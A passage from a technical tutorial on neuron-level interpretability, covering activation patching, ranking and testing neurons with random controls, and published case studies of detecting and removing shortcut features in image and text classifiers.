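In mixture-of-experts models, patching can also change which expert a token goes to. Gradient estimates don't capture this effect, because a very small change in activation normally leaves the choice of expert the same. It is therefore especially important to check gradient estimates against exact patches in these models.

### 3. Choose the score, layer and token position

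The hotel company wants to explain a choice between two answers, so its score is the logit of " good" minus the logit of " bad" at the last token. Each answer is a single token in GPT-2. If the answers were longer, the company could score just the first token of each, provided those tokens differ.

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so position matters. In "The staff were helpful. Overall, the stay was", the opinion is in the fourth token, "helpful", but the model gives its answer at the tenth, "was". A neuron that matters at "helpful" may detect that word, while one that matters at "was" may promote the answer.

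A coarse search can show where to look. The company compares the prompt with a version that has "rude" instead of "helpful", and swaps the residual stream between them at one layer and one position at a time. With 12 layers and 10 positions, that would take 120 runs per pair. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at the first three tokens, which come before the changed word, are the same in both prompts. Swapping them would have no effect, so only 84 runs are needed.

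Swapping the fourth position at the input to the first layer transfers the whole effect, because the prompts differ only at that position. In the illustrative results, swapping the last position transfers 5 percent of the effect at the input to layer 6 and 80 percent at the input to layer 10. Most of the information that decides the answer therefore reaches the last token between those layers. The company decides to rank neurons at the last token, but includes all 12 layers in case an earlier one matters.

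Positions are harder to match in images, since the top left corner may show sky in one image and a horse's ear in another. When the two images are unrelated, patching a channel at all positions together makes more sense.

### 4. Build contrastive pairs

The company next needs many pairs like "helpful" and "rude". It could write them by hand from its labelled comments, changing only the words that carry the opinion. CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, can turn a spreadsheet of such pairs into a circuit search. The user describes the columns in a short file:

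```yaml
name: hotel_comments
source:
  type: csv
  path: ranking_pairs.csv
schema:
  prompt: praise
  answer: praise_answer
  corrupted: complaint
  corrupted_answer: complaint_answer
metric: logit_diff
```

CircuitKIT checks that the two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens and by default drops pairs that do not. Patching compares activations position by position, so if the adjective in one prompt has two tokens and the adjective in the other has one, every later word would be matched to the wrong position. In Seth and colleagues' own test, which used prompts that a model should either refuse or answer, this filter kept 265 of 334 rows.

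If the data contain only the original comments, CircuitKIT can generate the other half of each pair, for example by replacing a name with another name of the same type, or a word with another of the same part of speech. Someone should read a sample of the results, because a replacement may not change the right answer. Replacing "helpful" with "tall" swaps one adjective for another but does not turn praise into a complaint. The toolkit can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence. These changes are useful for testing whether a finished circuit is robust, but not for finding one, because the right answer stays the same.

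CircuitKIT can grade a dataset as green, yellow or red before a search. Its checks include whether each answer is a single token, whether the classes are balanced, and whether the model answers correctly often enough. The last check matters because there is little point in looking for the neurons behind an ability the model lacks.

The hotel company writes 240 pairs. It discards 24 because the two comments differ in length and another 16 because the model gets at least one comment wrong, which leaves 200. Dropping the model's mistakes makes the patching results easier to interpret, but the conclusions then apply only to comments that the model gets right.

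For images, a good pair might be a photograph of a zebra and a copy with the stripes painted over. A photograph of a horse is easier to find, but it will also differ in background, lighting and pose, so patching may identify units that respond to any of these.

Two of CircuitKIT's methods, IBCircuit and CD-T, need no pairs. IBCircuit trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible while preserving the model's performance. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, then follows both through the network. Both methods suit data with no natural opposite, but they lack the control that a pair provides, so a component that the model needs for any fluent answer may rank highly even if it plays no part in the choice between two answers.

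Their results can also differ from those of methods that use pairs. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, CD-T's circuit scored well on faithfulness, with 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under zero ablation. But none of its top 15 components was among the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. Twelve of CD-T's 15 were MLP layers, and the earlier list contains only attention heads, so the lack of overlap does not prove that CD-T was wrong.

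CircuitKIT is source-available, not open source. Anyone can read the code and use it for research, education or audits, but commercial use requires a separate licence. A company like the one in this example would have to buy a licence or use other tools. Version 1.0 runs on TransformerLens 2, and support for TransformerLens 3 is planned.

### 5. Rank on one part of the data and test on another

Testing every neuron separately would produce many false positives. Suppose none of the 36,864 neurons affects the score and the company tests each at the 5 percent level. It should expect

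36,864 × 0.05 ≈ 1,843

neurons to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.05/36,864, or about 0.0000014. That would prevent nearly all false positives, but it could also reject many neurons with real but modest effects.

A better solution is to choose the neurons on one set of pairs and measure their effect on another. In their validation experiment, Seth and colleagues used 256 examples to find circuits and another 256 to evaluate them. The hotel company uses 100 pairs for each step. It splits them by opinion word, so that every pair with "rude" is in the same half. Otherwise a neuron that only detects the word "rude" could do well in both halves, and the test would not show whether it responds to complaints in general.

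The company ranks the neurons by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every swap from gradients. This code does it for one pair and one layer:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
good = model.tokenizer.encode(" good")[0]
bad = model.tokenizer.encode(" bad")[0]

with model.trace(complaint):
    other = model.transformer.h[9].mlp.c_proj.input[0, -1].save()

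with model.trace(praise):
    neurons = model.transformer.h[9].mlp.c_proj.input
    here = neurons[0, -1].save()
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    with (logits[good] - logits[bad]).backward():
        slope = neurons.grad[0, -1].save()

estimate = (other - here) * slope
```

In GPT-2, the `c_proj` weights turn the neurons' activations into the MLP layer's output, so the input to `c_proj` is the activations. The index −1 selects the last token. The result has 3,072 numbers, one per neuron, and a negative number means that giving the neuron its value from the complaint should lower the score.

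The company averages these estimates over the 100 ranking pairs. It then measures the exact effect of patching each of the 200 neurons with the most negative averages, which takes 20,000 runs instead of the 3,686,400 needed for all neurons, and keeps the 20 that lower the score most. Patching all 20 together lowers the score by 0.84 on the ranking pairs.

On the test pairs, the average score is 1.8 for praise and −0.6 for complaints, a gap of 2.4. Swapping the 20 neurons lowers the score for praise by 0.60, or 25 percent of the gap. The effect is smaller than on the ranking pairs, as expected. The company chose the neurons for their results on the ranking pairs, which were partly due to luck, so 0.60 is the figure to report.

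The company needs only one test to make a claim about the group. To make claims about each neuron, it needs 20 tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is far easier to meet than 0.0000014. It should also report the size of each effect, because almost every neuron changes the score a little, and with enough pairs even a negligible effect can become statistically significant.

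The test pairs are good for only one final check. If the company sees the result, replaces five neurons and tests again on the same pairs, it is using them for selection and needs new ones.

### 6. Compare with random neurons from the same layers

A drop of 0.60 might still be what any 20 neurons would produce. Suppose 3 of the company's neurons are in layer 7, 9 are in layer 9 and 8 are in layer 10. It draws 199 random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer and patches each group on the test pairs. The largest drop is 0.09. None of the random groups does as well as the chosen one, so

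p = (1 + 0) / (199 + 1) = 0.005

Without matching the layers, the company might only show that it had picked good ones.

This control is still rather easy to beat because many neurons have nearly the same activation in both comments, so swapping them changes little. For a stricter comparison, the company draws random neurons whose activations change about as much between praise and complaints as those of the chosen neurons. The largest drop rises to 0.21, still well below the chosen neurons' 0.60, so the size of the activation change doesn't fully explain their effect. Randomizing the model's weights would instead test whether the ranking method depends on what the model learned.

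Random controls are less informative for large circuits because they overlap heavily with the circuit being tested. In their refusal test, Seth and colleagues found a circuit that scored 1.71 times as high as random circuits of the same size. But it contained 256 of the model's 364 components, so any random circuit of that size must share at least 148 components with it. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of which components matter most.

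### 7. Report the settings

Seth and colleagues' refusal circuit also shows why a report needs to state the type of ablation. They scored it on a scale where 1 is the full model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and 0 is its tendency to refuse harmless ones. When they gave the components outside the circuit their values from the paired prompts, the circuit scored 0.85, which suggests that it explains most of the refusals. When they set those components to zero instead, it scored −2.61, which means that the remaining model leaned towards complying with harmful requests.

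The hotel company's report could contain the following entries:

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, with the exact Hugging Face version |
| Software | NNsight 0.8.4, with the versions of Transformers and PyTorch |
| Weights | Original, no folding or centring |
| Units | 36,864 MLP neurons, after the nonlinear function, at the last token |
| Score | Logit of " good" minus logit of " bad" |
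| Baseline for the ranking | The neuron's value on the paired complaint |
| Intervention | Swap all 20 neurons together, from complaint into praise |
| Data | 100 pairs for ranking and 100 for testing, split by opinion word; 40 of 240 pairs dropped |
| Result | Drop of 0.60 on the test pairs, 25 percent of the gap |
| Controls | 199 random groups from the same layers, largest drop 0.09; 0.21 when matched for change in activation |
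| Random seeds | One for the split and one for the random groups |

The seeds let others reproduce the split and the random groups. Repeating the analysis with several splits shows how much the list depends on the choice of pairs. If only 8 of the 20 neurons appear in most repeats, the company should describe the group's effect rather than name individual neurons as responsible.

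## Finding shortcuts in real classifiers

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should play no part in the decision, like the hospital tag on a chest X-ray. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* notes that ordinary testing often misses shortcuts. Test images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the tag predicts the label in both and accuracy looks fine. Other medical examples in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) are surgical ink on skin photographs, chest drains, and left and right markers on X-rays.

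Several teams have used rankings of neurons or features to look for shortcuts in trained classifiers, and some then tried to remove what they found.

### Searching neurons by text

SemanticLens is an open-source tool that turns a network's neurons into a searchable index. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe how it works:

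1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most (30 for ImageNet). Crop each one to the part the neuron responded to, using concept relevance propagation.
2. Convert the crops into lists of numbers with an image-text model such as CLIP, and average the lists. The average is the neuron's embedding.
3. Convert a search text, such as "palm tree", with the same model, and score every neuron by

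match = cos(text, neuron) − cos(empty text, neuron)

4. Use concept relevance propagation again to measure how much each neuron contributed to a class on test images.

The subtraction removes a neuron's similarity to text in general. If a neuron's cosine similarity is 0.27 with "palm tree" and 0.20 with the empty text, its match is 0.07. The first three steps describe what a neuron responds to, and the last adds an attribution. None of the four steps changes the neuron and reruns the network.

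To audit a class, the analyst writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. Each neuron gets its best match from each list. A high-relevance neuron is suspicious if it matches only the spurious list. If it matches neither list, the analyst needs to look at its images, since it may respond to a shortcut nobody thought of.

The labels depend on the examples that activate each neuron most strongly, so they can mislead in the ways already described for other labelling tools. In Dreyer and colleagues' own comparison of labelling quality, SemanticLens averaged 0.54 at its best settings across three datasets and five networks, while CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.59.

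### An ImageNet model's idea of an ox

Dreyer and colleagues audited a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, starting with the class "ox". Some highly relevant neurons matched none of the researchers' initial labels, which included horns, grass and ploughing. The images that activated these neurons most showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all common in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. A later audit also found a neuron for carts.

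To test whether people, palm trees and carts affect the "ox" logit, the researchers generated pictures of them without an ox and compared the logits with those for real pictures of oxen. For pictures of only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the logits were easy to tell apart from those for oxen (AUC above 0.98). For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time.

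A comparison with a VGG-16 supports the audit. Both networks had relevant neurons for carts, but only the ResNet had one for palm trees. When the generated pictures showed palm trees instead of savanna, the ResNet's "ox" logits changed much more than the VGG-16's. However, a top-five answer is a weak test, because the list always contains five classes, even if some are unlikely, and an ox is a reasonable guess for a picture of a cart.

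The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". These results come from matches and relevance scores, so they identify possible shortcuts but do not measure how often those shortcuts cause mistakes. The ImageNet audit did not change the model.

### Repairing a melanoma classifier

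Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on photographs from the public ISIC 2019 dataset to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. The image-text model was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious concepts came from earlier studies and included rulers, plasters, hair and red skin.

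Neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class, while neurons for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer without retraining. In the second, they took out the training images with artefacts, pasted artefacts onto random images, and retrained the network.

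Both repairs raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. The full test set has 2,533 images, and about 18 percent of ISIC 2019 is melanoma, so this gain is small, at most about six images.

The researchers then pasted rulers and plasters onto clean images, or gave the images a reddish tint. The pruned network was still highly sensitive to these changes. For instance, the tint lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20 percent. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity.

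The higher accuracy after pruning is poor evidence that the 40 neurons carried the shortcuts. Clean images contain no rulers or plasters, so removing the neurons can improve accuracy on those images only where the neurons respond to something else. Removing 40 random neurons from the same layer would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

It is also puzzling that the red tint lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images. If red skin counts towards "other", the tint should make the network more likely to answer "other", which is correct for those images. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, so the test may have measured a response to oddly coloured lesions.

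### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested the repair more clearly in the SHIFT experiment, reported in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

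The researchers took four steps:

1. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and kept the 67 features in the resulting circuit.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most and the tokens whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
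3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an option, they trained the classifier further on the original data, in which gender still predicted profession.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Matches gender (chance is 50%) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
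| 55 features removed, chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four where the classifier was least accurate. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that limits the classifier's input to how strongly a text relates to chosen concepts.

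These results are much stronger evidence than the melanoma repair because the test data include people whose gender and profession point to different answers, such as male nurses and female professors. A classifier that still relied on gender would misclassify them. Choosing features by inspecting them worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced data's gender labels, which an analyst would not normally have.

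The comparison with neurons is less fair. Removing 55 features, each spread over many neurons, is a larger change than removing 55 neurons, and the researchers set the neurons to their averages instead of zero. They had also planned to select neurons by inspecting them, but dropped this comparison because almost none were interpretable.

SHIFT is close to the fairer test of SAEs that Marks later proposed. It worked on a small model, in a task with two professions and one strong shortcut. Marks and colleagues say it doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but they had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves.

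### Planted artefacts in four medical datasets

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, looked for shortcuts in skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings (ECGs). Some were already in the data, such as plasters next to harmless moles. The researchers also planted one artefact in a single class of each dataset, so that they had a known shortcut to check their results against.

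They clustered relevance scores from LRP to find groups of images, or groups of neurons, that the networks used in unusual ways. Whether a shortcut showed up depended on the method:

- Clustering pixel heatmaps revealed a planted black circle around skin lesions, which was always in about the same place. It did not group the pictures with rulers, but clustering the relevance of hidden channels did.
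- Extra brightness in X-rays was hard to find by comparing neurons but easy to find by comparing images.
- A planted timestamp in the endoscopy images and static noise in the ECGs did not always stand out as unusual, because the networks relied on them so heavily. Looking for typical patterns of relevance worked better.

Every artefact that they considered turned up with at least one method, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

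To remove an artefact, they found a direction for it with a linear classifier, as in TCAV. They then either fine-tuned the network with a penalty on the gradient along that direction, or removed the direction from the activations without further training. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50, first on clean test images and then with the artefact added to images of every class.

| Data and planted artefact | Original network | Fine-tuned with penalty | Direction removed |
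|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 87% / 28% | 86% / 76% | 82% / 59% |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 97% / 62% | 97% / 96% | 83% / 92% |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 81% / 44% | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% |

Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage with almost no loss on clean images. Removing the direction lowered accuracy on clean endoscopy images by 14 points, probably because the direction also carried useful information. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage. When they removed the direction only from images that seemed to contain the artefact, accuracy on clean images returned to its original level.

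They also compared directions with single neurons as detectors of artefacts. Directions were generally better at finding the affected images, even though the researchers used validation data to choose the best neuron. The best layer differed from one artefact to another.

### A chest drain that gives away the diagnosis

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize the drain instead of the collapsed lung. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find this shortcut by judging SAE features.

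The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. They used an SAE to extract 12,288 features from the image encoder and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled these features and scored them from 0 to 10. It gave 24 features a score of at least 8 when prompted to judge whether each marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 38 when given a more general prompt to judge whether each was a spurious cue. The 38 included features for ECG leads, printed text and the edges of the image.

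The researchers used the high-scoring features to sort other X-rays into those likely and unlikely to contain a cue. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gave a direction v. They then trained the classifier again with an extra penalty. In its simplest form, for a linear classifier with weights w, it is

penalty = λ(w · v)²

The product w · v is the slope that TCAV calculates, so a large λ pushes the classifier to ignore that direction. Up to seven more directions covered other ways the cues vary. Together, the eight directions captured 98 percent of the length of a drain direction calculated from human labels, whereas eight random directions among the encoder's 768 dimensions would typically capture about 10 percent.

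Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3 percent for the original classifier and 56.0 percent for one trained on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56 percent. But each group had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and 56 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers.

The setup also helped the procedure in two ways. The researchers calculated the directions using X-rays from a set they had balanced with drain labels, although the calculation did not use the individual labels. The general prompt also mentioned medical equipment, but did not ask specifically about drains.

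*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) mentions work in which pathologists interpreted SAE features to audit and steer Virchow2, a model for tissue images. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes PathoROB, a comparison of 20 pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology. This grouping alone does not show that a classifier relies on the centre, but when the PathoROB researchers deliberately linked centres to labels, models that made such technical cues easier to access led to more errors.

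### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A ruler neuron is easier to find if you are already looking for rulers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and name dog breeds. They trained some of the networks on data in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

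To check whether each network used its shortcut, the researchers took images that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the tag, stripes or blur, and counted how many switched to that class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of the images switched, and as clean if fewer than 10 percent did.

Heatmaps from four attribution methods highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps from a clean network also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 when the tag was in the picture, so someone who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a network relies on it when it doesn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

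TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without such false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for clean and shortcut networks were too similar to tell apart. A SemanticLens audit can also miss a shortcut that is on neither list if nobody inspects the unmatched neurons.

In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

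| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, explanations made people less confident in it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The ranking of training images lowered the clean network's rating just as much.

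*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a way to compare types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a 2021 study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues found that the success of attribution methods depended on the task and the shortcut.

SHIFT and the search through unmatched neurons might do better than heatmaps, because the analyst reads a list of the units that matter and does not have to guess the shortcut first. A fair test would give analysts some clean networks and some with planted shortcuts, without telling them which is which, and count both the shortcuts they find and their false alarms.

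Some shortcuts would be hard to recognize even from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes earlier work in which networks could predict a patient's race from medical images that gave human experts no visible clue. If a neuron responded to such a signal, its strongest examples might seem to have nothing in common.

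### Unpublished failures and uncertain causes

Readers cannot tell from published cases how often these tools work. Suppose 20 teams each audit a classifier with one hidden shortcut, and five find it. If only those five publish, readers see five successes in five attempts, although the true rate is one in four. The other 15 teams may not know they failed, because an audit that misses a shortcut looks the same as an audit of a clean model. Researchers can measure the success rate by planting shortcuts themselves, provided they also report the ones they miss.

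Retraining made the melanoma classifier much less sensitive to rulers and plasters, which suggests that its training data had caused that sensitivity. But retraining changes every layer, so it can't show that the neurons SemanticLens identified were responsible.

Activation patching could test this more directly, using photographs of the same lesion with and without a ruler. The classifier processes the photograph with the ruler, but the suspected neurons are set to their values from the photograph without it. If this removes most of the ruler's effect on the melanoma score, the effect passes through those neurons. If the score hardly changes, the ruler acts mainly through other neurons, or other neurons compensate. The hotel company's controls also apply here: patching random neurons from the same layers, and testing on data that was not used to select the suspected neurons.
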